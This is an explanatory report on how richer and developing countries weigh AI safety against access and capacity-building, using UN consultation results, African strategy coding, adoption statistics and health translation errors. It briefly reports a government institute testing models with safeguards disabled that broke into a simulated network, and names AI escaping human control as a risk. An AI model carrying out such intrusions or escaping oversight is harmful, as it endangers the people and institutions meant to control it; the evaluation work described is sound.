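# AI safety and development priorities in relations between developed and developing countries

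## What do AI safety and development mean in relations between richer and poorer countries?

Safety and development are two of the main concerns that governments bring to international talks on artificial intelligence (AI). Richer states have led the work on safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Many developing countries are more concerned with gaining access to the technology, learning to use and govern it themselves, and receiving a fair share of what it earns. Summits, UN talks and aid programmes now deal with both, and participants often use "safety" to refer to quite different dangers.

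On 1 December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published results from its hardest simulated company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The testers had not planted any way in. They had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models are able to do, which is more than the public versions would agree to do.

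On 28 February, Rwanda's Ministry of Health began giving AI-enabled smartphones to community health workers, starting with 92 of them in the rural sector of Bweyeye, according to Umunota's *AI-powered smartphones rolled out to community health workers*. The ministry wants the phones to help detect disease and guide treatment. A pilot with the Gates Foundation, described in Tech Labari's *Rwanda to Pilot AI Across 50 Health Clinics*, has similar aims. But many AI tools work mainly in English, and about 75% of Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda. Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan AI company Digital Umuganda, said in Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (2026) that tools without Kinyarwanda "would pose a serious barrier to effective care".

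The barrier may be lower than Niyonkuru fears, at least for the large commercial models. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), published in *Nature Health*, scored answers from language models and local clinicians on 11 measures. The best two models averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and one of them, Gemini-2, scored an average of 0.83 points higher than local general practitioners. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still outscored the clinicians, and each answer cost less than one five-hundredth as much as a clinician's. However, the study graded answers, and a good answer on a phone does not guarantee that a patient in Bweyeye gets the right treatment.

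### The main terms

AISI was looking for *model risk*, the danger that comes from what an AI system can do, such as aiding a cyberattack or escaping human control. Niyonkuru was describing *deployment risk*, which comes from how and where people use a system. A model can pose one risk without the other. For example, a model far too weak to attack a company network may still misread a mother's description of her child's fever.

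*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change quickly. In April 2026, AISI reported the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Eight months later, two models had succeeded against a hardened one. AISI is an *AI safety institute*, a public body that tests AI models and studies their risks, though some of these institutes, including AISI, now have "security" in their names.

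*Developing countries* are low- and middle-income states. This broad category includes both India, which has its own public computing programme, and Malawi. China is hard to classify because its government calls it a developing country, but its companies build some of the world's leading AI models. *Capacity-building* is help that lets a country develop, use, test and govern AI itself. It can overlap with safety work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body of 40 experts, lists new national and regional AI safety institutes among the ways to build capacity, so a government that paid for a testing laboratory in Nairobi would support both capacity-building and safety.

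The meaning of "safety" depends a good deal on where the speaker works. Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with help from more than 100 experts, came out of the summit process that richer states began and covers the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI. Kenya's national strategy names labour displacement and the power of foreign platforms as concerns. Richer states also differ among themselves. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July 2026, the American delegate stressed adoption and economic growth, while the European Union's delegate warned against a race to the bottom.

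### Proximate and structural safety

Iluobe and Selvan (2026) sort these dangers differently in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, an essay on African AI policy. *Proximate safety* concerns near-term and fairly tractable risks from systems already in use, such as disinformation, election manipulation, surveillance, biased algorithms, and cybercrime. Their example is Kenya's 2022 election, when altered audio clips and social media bots helped amplify ethnic tensions. *Structural safety* concerns longer-term risks that grow as systems become more capable, such as the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democratic accountability and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

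A national parliament can act on proximate risks through regulation, oversight of platforms and cooperation with firms. Structural risks cross borders and are hard to undo once they appear, so they call for international coordination and a real part in making the rules. Iluobe and Selvan don't rank one kind of risk above the other, and they point out that the two are connected, since widespread disinformation can weaken the oversight that keeps power from concentrating.

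It would be easy to equate proximate safety with deployment risk and structural safety with model risk. They do not match. Model and deployment risk differ in where a danger comes from, whereas proximate and structural safety differ in how soon it arrives and which institutions can deal with it. All four combinations occur:

| | Proximate | Structural |
|---|---|---|
| Model risk | A criminal uses a capable model to break into a bank | An advanced system escapes human control |
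| Deployment risk | A clinic's tool gives bad advice in Kinyarwanda | A state's public services come to depend on systems it cannot inspect |

Both sides' usual definitions cover the bottom right corner least. Safety institutes mostly test models, which shows little about a country's dependence on its supplier. A ministry judging a single health project has little reason to consider that dependence either.

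Iluobe and Selvan call their distinction a heuristic, and it has some weaknesses. They build on the work of Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who in 2019 separated structural risks, which arise from the way AI changes incentives and power, from accidents and misuse. Iluobe and Selvan count a system that pursues the wrong goals as a structural risk, though it looks more like an accident. They also cite Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone's warning that near-term and long-term labels can mix up how soon a danger comes with how certain or severe it is.

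Timing is a problem in practice too. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, describes attacks on large data centres in the Gulf in June 2026. The outages spread to banking, payments and transport in neighbouring states that had no part in the conflict. Dependence on foreign infrastructure can reasonably be considered a structural risk, yet in this case the harm was immediate. The distinction is more useful for deciding who must act than for predicting when harm will occur.

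### What developing countries mean by development

"Development" is just as broad a word. It covers at least three concerns, and a policy that helps with one can hurt another.

Growth and public services are the most familiar development priorities. *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, a World Bank review of regional economic data from October 2026, argues that most developing economies will gain more from adapting existing systems than from building frontier models. It favours "small AI", cheap tools for a particular task that work in local languages and with little bandwidth or computing power. A tool's benefits depend on the services around it. The Scientific Panel cites India, where AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. That programme prevented blindness because a care network already existed to treat the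 people it identified.

A second concern is how the gains are divided between countries. A few firms dominate several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI, and the Scientific Panel warns that this lets them charge high prices. It also warns that governments that rely on taxing wages could lose revenue if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital in a handful of countries. Stauffacher is more worried about exports. Call centres, transcription and junior software work have helped poorer economies develop, but they consist largely of tasks that current AI automates early. A country could therefore improve its clinics with an imported model and still end up worse off if it pays fees abroad while its call centres lose their foreign clients.

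Countries without computing infrastructure or testing capacity also have less influence over technical standards. The Scientific Panel warns that they may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its safeguards and how well it suits local conditions. Cheaper access does not solve this and might make it worse if it ties a government more closely to one foreign supplier. Richardson's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* records a related point from delegates in Geneva, that wealth comes from capacity rather than from access alone.

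### The AI divide in figures

The *AI divide* is the gap between countries in computing power, data, skills, models and use of AI. The Scientific Panel describes a sequence that runs from the technology itself to access, adoption, diffusion and finally economic results. The figures in circulation measure different stages of this sequence, so no single number measures the whole divide.

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The Scientific Panel's 75% figure refers to where the clusters are located. An American company's data centre in the Gulf would count for the Gulf, so location is an imperfect guide to control. Press accounts have nonetheless treated the figure as a measure of ownership.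 The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026), for instance, says the United States "controls" three-quarters of the computing power.

The 90% figure is also a poor measure of the divide between rich and poor countries, because the remaining 10% covers Japan and nearly all of Europe as well as every developing country outside China. The Scientific Panel says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Other figures better show the position of the poorest regions. Sub-Saharan Africa has 18% of the world's people but 0.6% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to the World Bank, and some 900 million people there are offline.

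The figures for AI use most often heard in Geneva were 27% of working-age people in the Global North and 15% in the Global South, which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave on 7 July. They come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), which gives 27.5% and 15.4%. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that Microsoft's figures for the second quarter of 2026 were 28.8% and 16.2%, with a world average of 18.8%.

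| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

AI use has grown by about a quarter in both developed and developing countries since early 2025, so the ratio between them has hardly changed. Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but it would be fairer to say that developing countries are keeping pace from a much lower base.

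Microsoft's series estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used any generative AI product during the period. It starts from usage data on Microsoft's own products and adjusts for device market share, internet access and population. The estimates must depend more on those adjustments in countries where most people go online by phone and few machines run Windows. The series also counts a person who tried a chatbot once as a user, while the Scientific Panel defines adoption much more narrowly, as the integration of AI into everyday work. A World Bank comparison is closer to this definition. About 23% of formal firms in India report using some form of AI, against 43% in the United States, and the difference is larger for advanced uses.

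Unequal internet access explains some of the gap in AI use. Microsoft puts internet access at 90.1% in the Global North and 65.7% in the Global South. Dividing AI use by internet access gives about 31 AI users for every 100 people online in the North and 23 in the South. This estimate is rough because the AI figures cover only people of working age, but it suggests that connecting the third of people in the South who are offline would narrow the gap without closing it. Digital skills also differ, at 70.1% in the North and 48.2% in the South.

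Language also affects AI use. Microsoft's earlier *AI Diffusion Report* found that, even after allowing for income and internet access, use was lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text for models to learn from. This gap may not last. By early 2026, AI use in Laos was among the fastest growing in the world, and Microsoft thinks better support for local languages helped increase use across Asia.

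The best-known figure on influence dates from September 2024, when the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, that were party to none of the major international initiatives on AI governance. Nobody seems to have updated the count. The Scientific Panel repeated it in July 2026, credited it to the UN's trade and development agency, and described the 118 as "not engaged" in the major discussions. That wording is stronger than the original and is now out of date, since the Global Dialogue is a UN process with a place for all 193 member states. But a country can have a place and still lack influence. Richardson reports that African representatives complained in Geneva that high visa refusal rates keep their experts out of such meetings. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy to base their arguments on.

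### Why each side needs the other

Richer states that worry about frontier AI want safety rules to apply widely because the worst dangers can cross borders. An attacker can work from any country, and so can anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are free to copy, run and adapt. The model's maker can neither monitor how people use it nor intervene. Developing countries want chips, computing time, models and expertise that are mostly held in richer countries. Stauffacher concludes that most nations will reject a binding agreement on extreme risks if countries that already have the technology seem to be using the agreement to stop others from developing it.

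That is a judgement about how governments will behave, and the compute figures give some reason to doubt it. If the United States and China hold 90% of leading computing power, an agreement between them would cover most frontier training without any other country signing. But it would do less about what happens after training, when copies of a model spread and data centres open in new places, so wide adherence matters more for controlling use than for controlling development.

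Developing countries also have more choice than one might infer from the compute figures. Chinese companies release several of their leading models with open weights, and Switzerland has published a fully open model, Apertus. If the World Bank is right that most of the gains lie in adapting existing systems, much of what a health ministry needs is electricity, internet connections, data in its own language and trained staff, rather than what AISI was testing in December. Richer states can supply these without handing over a model that breaks into company networks. Cyber defence is an exception, because a government whose banks face attackers using frontier models may well want frontier models of its own.

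## What do developing countries ask for first?

Governments of developing countries usually ask for capacity before safety. Most of the available evidence fits this pattern, but the evidence is limited and rarely shows how much weight a government gives to each.

The best-known finding comes from a UN consultation. In the six months before the Global Dialogue, its organisers asked governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups what the meeting should deal with, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Brookings later sharpened the contrast in a discussion question for officials and experts, changing "most other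 groups" to "nearly every other" group and calling the result a split.

### How the UN arrived at its ranking

The press release gives no percentages and no account of the method. The best clue is the consultation form, which appears in a reply from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. Question 9 listed seven themes from the General Assembly resolution that set up the Dialogue:

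- safety, security and trustworthiness
- capacity-building
- the wider effects of AI, from the economy and ethics to culture and language
- making different countries' rules work together
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- openly available software, data and models

Respondents could choose up to four. They did not have to put their choices in order.

The ranking therefore probably shows how many respondents in each group ticked each theme, though the UN does not confirm this. Suppose 100 governments replied, and 90 ticked capacity-building and 85 ticked safety. Capacity-building would rank first, but at least 75 governments would have ticked both. The UN does not appear to have published figures showing whether the real gap was five percentage points or fifty.

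The wording may also have widened the gap. Respondents chose themes for "urgent action and active engagement by your entity", so the question was partly about their own work. A ministry that runs training programmes has a reason to tick capacity-building even if its minister is very worried about cyberattacks, and a laboratory that tests models has a reason to tick safety. The themes also overlap. A government worried about a biased welfare algorithm could have ticked human rights or human oversight and left safety blank, whereas one that wanted computing power and trained staff had one obvious choice, capacity-building.

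The published results have no breakdown by region or income either, so "governments" could include Germany as well as Malawi. The ranking compares governments with all other respondents, though it is often taken as a sign of what poorer countries want. Many of those other respondents were probably from developing countries. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. Asia includes Japan and Singapore, so the regional figure does not give the share from developing countries.

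### What African governments write and what they say

Iluobe and Selvan studied governments one by one. They gathered 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements that ten African countries and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also assessed the national AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union's continental strategy. They read every document in full and coded it by hand because they judged the collection too small and too mixed in length, language and type for software to sort by topic.

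Iluobe and Selvan coded each strategy for tone, development emphasis, safety and framework depth. Tone could be enthusiastic, instrumental (AI as a tool that needs managing) or cautious. Development emphasis measured how far the strategy presented AI as a source of economic change and better public services. Safety measured the prominence of ethics, governance and risk management, and framework depth measured the detail on implementation, monitoring and enforcement. For the speeches and statements, they also assigned each government a posture. "Development Champions" talk mainly about growth, "Governance Advocates" stress ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers" combine large economic ambitions with a substantial discussion of risk.

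Iluobe and Selvan scored all thirteen national strategies "High" for development emphasis. Nigeria connects AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub. Benin and Mauritania, which have much less digital capacity, use similar language. The uniform score is less informative than it looks, because governments write AI strategies largely to explain what their countries could gain from AI, and it is hard to imagine one that would score "Low". Iluobe and Selvan did not score strategies from richer countries for comparison, and they accept that countries outside Africa also put adoption ahead of governance.

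The safety scores vary much more. Nigeria and Morocco scored "High", Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda "Medium-high", and South Africa "Medium". The other six, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia, scored "Low". Nigeria's strategy contains a formal framework for assessing risks and sorts them into categories. Nigeria and Morocco also scored "High" on development, so a country can evidently put a strong emphasis on both. The scores measure how prominent each subject is, not which one a government would choose if it had to pick.

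Nine countries appear in both halves of the study, so their strategies can serve as a check on what their leaders say in public:

| Country | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches and statements | Difference in speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Two steps lower |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Two steps lower |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | One step lower |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | One step lower |
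| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | None |
| Morocco | High | High | None |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | None |
| Zambia | Low | Low | None |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | One step higher |

Safety is less prominent in the speeches of four countries and more prominent in those of one. Ethiopia has one of the two largest drops, and the essay's opening quotation, "Our Slumber Worries Me More Than AI", comes from its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed. Morocco stands out in the other direction, as the only country whose speeches and statements scored below "High" for development.

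The drop has at least two possible explanations. Political leaders may care less about safety than the officials who draft their strategies. Or a long document may have room for a chapter on risk, while a minister trying to attract investors has only ten minutes to speak. Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often include aspirations a government cannot carry out, and that the content of a speech depends on its occasion and audience. Their data cannot be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

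When African governments do discuss safety, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to structural risks, though their conclusion says such risks seemingly receive none. The milder claim is easier to defend, because Kenya's strategy raises "data colonialism", the extraction of a country's data for the profit of foreign companies. This, like the strategy's concern about platforms, comes close to what the essay calls structural risk.

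The study's sample is also small. It has thirty-five texts from eleven sources, about three each, so a single speech could change a country's score. Iluobe and Selvan don't report testing whether a second reader would have given the same scores. They left out some statements because of language and translation problems, which is a significant gap in a sample that includes Morocco, Ethiopia and Côte d'Ivoire. They also counted only statements in which AI was a central focus, so a budget speech that put money into cybersecurity would not appear. Most African states have no AI strategy, and Iluobe and Selvan infer that those states probably pay even less attention to safety, which is plausible but untested.

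The study measures public framing, not how governments spend their money or what their diplomats say in closed meetings. The low scores are compatible with the view that governments attend to safety once they have met more basic needs, but they would be much the same if ministers had never received a briefing on frontier AI. Some people, including the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, whom Iluobe and Selvan quote, think Africa should not even be talking about AI while people lack electricity.

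### The September 2026 speeches

By September 2026, AI had become one of the main subjects at the UN General Assembly. In the annual general debate, 128 delegations raised it, up from five four years earlier, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). A total of 194 delegations spoke, according to a Xinhua report by 尚 (2026), *第81届联合国大会一般性辩论闭幕*, so about two-thirds mentioned AI. More delegations spoke about AI than about climate change or human rights. The comparison with 2022 slightly overstates the growth in interest, because that year's debate took place before ChatGPT launched. The count also doesn't show whether a delegation wanted data centres, safety rules or both.

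Governments might also answer question 9 differently now, but nobody has asked them again. Two of the written submissions to the consultation are dated 30 April and 7 May. In September, according to Reuters, leaders from Africa, Asia and Latin America voiced growing concern after several AI safety breaches and warnings from prominent researchers.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, made one of the clearest requests at a Security Council session on AI, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic also attended. She said developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" and should not simply receive standards they had too little say in writing. She did not want AI to repeat the economic imbalances of earlier decades.

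This request is hard to classify as either safety or development. Wagner was asking for a part in building the technology and making its rules, and a government with that influence could use it to demand stricter testing or cheaper access. She objected to ready-made standards. Her speech reads more like a condition for accepting regulation, though a safety institute in London could see it as resistance to it.

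Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh spoke in more general terms, asking who designs AI, who benefits from it, who bears its risks and who answers for the harm. Rahman is Bangladesh's foreign minister, but he had also become president of the General Assembly on 8 September (Jayaraman, 2026, *Khalilur Rahman Assumes United Nations General Assembly Presidency*). He was chairing the debate when he gave the figure of 128, so his questions are better evidence of what he thought the whole assembly could agree on than of Bangladesh's own priorities. In his closing speech he called on member states to make sure that technological change serves people.

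### Positions from Asia and Latin America

This report has no study of Asia or Latin America comparable to Iluobe and Selvan's, and its evidence for those regions is mainly individual statements. Uruguay made the broadest of these in February 2026 for the Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN. According to *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), Uruguay said that success would depend on international cooperation, fair access to AI, shared prosperity, narrower digital divides and the use of AI for sustainable development. The paper's summary of the statement does not mention safety. A bloc this large tends to say what all its members can accept, so the omission may only mean that they had no common position on safety.

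Danish works at the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, but writes in a personal capacity. The article lists three priorities for those countries: the effects of AI on their economies and societies, access to AI and a share of its benefits, and less fragmented governance. Danish wants the Scientific Panel to calculate how much value AI companies extract from developing countries' data, and to find out whether firms' gains come from higher productivity or from replacing workers. Danish also asks the Panel to track access to frontier models specifically. This request is more ambitious than the World Bank's case for small, cheap tools, and suggests that some in developing countries would see "small AI" as an inferior substitute.

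The article discusses safety mostly when criticizing governance. Danish argues that too many separate forums discuss governance, and that the priorities of developing countries get lost among them. A foreign ministry with two people working on technology cannot follow the G7, the summits, the standards bodies and the UN at once.

Individual governments' priorities are more mixed. At the General Assembly in September 2025, Cuba called for common UN norms as soon as possible, both to release the benefits of AI and to reduce its risks, according to Digital Watch's *The 80th session of the UN General Assembly (UNGA 80)*. Singapore, a rich country, made a similar case for guardrails. Cuba's position shows that governments outside the rich world don't all see rules mainly as an obstacle.

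The choice of leaders for the Global Dialogue's four themes supports the same conclusion. In a letter of 8 June, published by the United Nations (2026), the co-chairs assigned the safety discussion to Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, and the head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. Ministers from Trinidad and Tobago and from Gabon helped lead the sessions on capacity and on opportunities. The co-chairs chose from 366 expressions of interest and wanted a geographical balance, so the appointments are weak evidence of national priorities. Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago are also much richer than most developing countries.

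Even the opening speakers differed in their order of priorities. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the co-chair from El Salvador, Egriselda López, says that taking part in AI governance requires skills, infrastructure, finance and institutions as well as a place in the discussions. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, then lists four priorities, with safety first and capacity third.

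Developing countries disagree about partners too, and two governments that both put capacity first may still want it from rival suppliers. Brookings reports that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama were among the countries that joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, in June. A month later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

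### Governments and their own civil society

Campaigners in developing countries often want things their governments did not put first. In its written submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance asks for agreed "AI red lines", which are uses of AI that are unacceptable because they endanger human rights, democracy or society. A government that plans to buy surveillance software has a reason to be less supportive of such limits.

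These groups' priorities, however, differ from those of a safety institute that tests frontier models. Just before the Geneva meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) made five demands, including an end to "AI extractivism", by which the groups mean the use of the South's labour, minerals, land, energy and water without giving its people power over AI or a fair share of the gains. It also called for action against corporate impunity, fairer rules on data, and investment in public computing power for the world.

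The remaining demand was for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate agreements. Every country has duties, but those that did more to cause a problem and have more money to address it have heavier ones. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes the principle as a basic norm for AI governance, citing the long-term damage that an extractive digital economy has done to the South. Most of this programme is about power and distribution, and a finance minister in a poor country could support much of it.

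Funding is the clearest point of agreement. CCG and GNI (2026), a joint submission from a Delhi research centre and the Global Network Initiative, an international coalition on digital rights, calls on the Dialogue to create dedicated funding for AI capacity-building that reaches civic groups as well as governments. After the meeting, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* called on states to define capacity broadly enough to include human rights expertise. Five coalitions, including the Global South Alliance, prepared that report, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The co-chairs' summary, in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also calls for capacity and "not access alone".

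The disagreement is more about who gets capacity than whether to build it. A new facial recognition system gives a police force more capacity in one sense, but civil society groups would also want a regulator able to inspect the system and lawyers able to challenge it in court.

Aneja and Gupta, of the research group Digital Futures Lab, make a more basic objection. They criticise "techno-developmentalism", the assumption that more access to AI is good in itself and that a country without it has a deficit to fill. They think the Dialogue showed this bias by placing opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights on its programme. They argue that talk of access hides the questions of who profits and whether AI helps development projects at all. They therefore differ somewhat from other campaigners, who assume that more computing power would help when they demand public provision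 of it.

Civil society groups do not necessarily speak for the public, whose views may be closer to those of their governments on this. International opinion polls have generally found more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America than in Europe and North America, but people can be excited about AI and still want strict rules for it. Pollsters also often run these surveys online, where respondents in poorer countries tend to be more urban and better educated than the general population. Online surveys are least likely to include people without internet access, whom capacity-building is supposed to reach.

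## Which AI harms fall on developing countries, and do current safety tests detect them?

Current safety tests detect some AI harms in developing countries but miss many others. Most tests measure what a model can do or which requests it refuses. But whether a system harms anyone also depends on the language people speak, what they use it for, and whether someone nearby can notice and correct its mistakes.

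### How a system can pass its tests and still cause harm

Orembo argues in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) that the same model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in another country. Orembo works at the policy institute Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. The examples given are ordinary ones, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers because they have few formal records, or an automated welfare system that cuts off a family that has no way to appeal.

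Common safeguards depend on other institutions functioning. For example, a transparency report might show that a lender's software rejects market traders unusually often. In a country with a strong regulator and an active press, that could lead to a fine or a scandal, but the report doesn't help the traders if nobody has the power or the staff to act on it.

The Scientific Panel's example of a language failure is in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "You have been given intravenous antibiotics" into a message about intravenous insecticides. *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025) reports this error from a test of Google Translate on 1,000 English sentences, 500 translated into Tigrinya and 500 into Amharic. Half the sentences came from World Health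 Organization pages and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries. Native speakers rated each translation for meaning and clinical risk, and a physician who speaks both languages checked the ratings.

Some other errors were just as serious. The software dropped the "non" from "strict non-weight bearing", left the name of the drug out of a prescription for amoxicillin, and changed five pounds to five kilograms. In both languages, over 17% of the mistranslations in the hospital text carried a high clinical risk. The researchers picked sentences to show a wide range of errors, so the rate in everyday use may well be lower. But the insecticide error was consistent and appeared in both kinds of text.

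Suppose a woman in northern Ethiopia has an infection and uses her phone to translate an English health page into Tigrinya. The page is correct, but the translation gives the treatment as insecticide, so she might not take her tablets. A local nurse would spot the mistake at once, perhaps sooner than anyone in a Boston hospital with no Tigrinya speakers on duty, but the nurse never sees the page. If the woman becomes seriously ill, she would have trouble proving what she had read on her phone, and the company that made the software is in another country.

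Different tests would have very different chances of finding this error:

| Test | What it measures | Would it find the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | Whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a weapon | No |
| Refusal test in Tigrinya | Whether a model declines harmful requests | No, because translating a health page is a harmless request |
| General translation test | Average quality across many kinds of text | Possibly, but a good average could hide it |
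| Review by Tigrinya-speaking clinicians | Whether medical text keeps its meaning | Yes |
| Trial with patients | What people do after reading the translation | Yes, and it would also show who catches the mistake |

The last two tests are the hardest to arrange. In *OpenWHO*, Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) found too few test sets for health translation in less-resourced languages (those with little digital text) and built one. Nigatu and colleagues tried two simple fixes, rewording the English and translating through a related language first, but neither reduced the clinical risk when the underlying translator was poor.

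The study is limited evidence of harm because it tested sentences and did not measure how many patients have acted on a bad translation. Google Translate is also a different kind of product from the chatbots that did well in Kinyarwanda in the Rwandan study, so their success does not guarantee good results in Tigrinya. Nor does the insecticide error prove that the Rwandan phones are unsafe. Each combination of tool, language and task needs its own test. The Scientific Panel similarly concludes that evaluators should test the deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, instead of the model alone.

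A few auditors already work this way. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes thirteen assessments of AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, carried out between 2022 and 2026 with a programme of GIZ, Germany's development agency. One system estimates coffee yields in Uganda from farmers' photographs, and another maps crops in the Indian state of Telangana. One team that used generative AI had carefully checked the system's answers and arranged for people to review sensitive topics. But it had no structured defence against hidden instructions in the system's inputs, and no plan for responding to an AI incident. Thirteen audits in about four years is few compared with how quickly ministries and companies are adopting these systems.

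### Why the Scientific Panel expects more harm in developing countries

The Scientific Panel gives several reasons why AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South. Governments and companies there rely on foreign software and have less capacity to limit or recover from an attack. AI systems also perform worse where local data are scarce. Safeguards designed elsewhere may not fit local habits. The Panel cites an East African scam that uses mobile money and a local language. A filter trained mainly on English messages about bank cards could easily miss it.

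These weaknesses can compound. For example, a fraudster might use AI to write convincing messages in a language that the phone company's filter handles badly. Victims are unlikely to recover their money if the police lack digital investigators and the platform has no local office. The same model could write the messages in Danish, but a Danish bank might stop or refund the transfer.

In a press release on the Panel's report, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, warned that AI could leave communities dependent on systems "built without them in mind" (United Nations, 2026).

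The Panel's explanation is plausible, but the Panel has less direct evidence of unequal harm than its wording suggests. When it states that the Global South is disproportionately vulnerable to misuse, it cites only a dataset of stereotypes in different languages, which does not measure misuse. It also reports that an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the Global South have had their images turned into sexualized deepfakes, a very large harm, but it gives no comparable figure for richer countries. It acknowledges that research on AI's effects comes mostly from high-income, English-language settings, so a lack of recorded cases in Chad or Laos is poor evidence of safety.

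Lower use of AI should also reduce some risks. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) accepts that adoption may be less widespread in Africa, but argues that the risks are just as urgent and could be more severe because communities are already vulnerable and short of resources. A country with fewer AI users might suffer fewer harmful errors in total, but each error could do more damage. People who never use AI can still lose a loan or a benefit because a lender or government agency uses it.

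### Ireri and colleagues' case for Africa-centric tests

Most of the harms described so far affect people one at a time. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) examines much larger ones. It defines a severe risk as one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage equal to 5% of a country's gross domestic product (GDP). The harm must also be sudden and must be one that would not have occurred without frontier AI. Hundreds of deaths or grave injuries within weeks also count as severe.

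The economic threshold is their most distinctive proposal. They compare it with the ones that companies and American states use:

| Source of threshold | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| California law | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| New York law | At least 100 | At least $1 billion |
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands | 5% of a country's GDP |

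A loss of $200 billion would equal about 6% of the United Kingdom's annual output but more than 150% of Kenya's. The UK could borrow and recover, while Kenya's currency might collapse and the country would need international help for decades. A threshold of 5% of annual output would be about $180 billion for the UK, $6.5 billion for Kenya and $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe. A company that looks only for damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars could overlook an attack that ruined a small economy.

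A threshold set as a share of GDP can exclude losses that a fixed dollar threshold would include. A $2 billion loss would count as catastrophic under California's law, but in Kenya it would fall well short of 5% of GDP. The death threshold is the same for every country, although a thousand deaths would be a far larger share of São Tomé's population than of Nigeria's.

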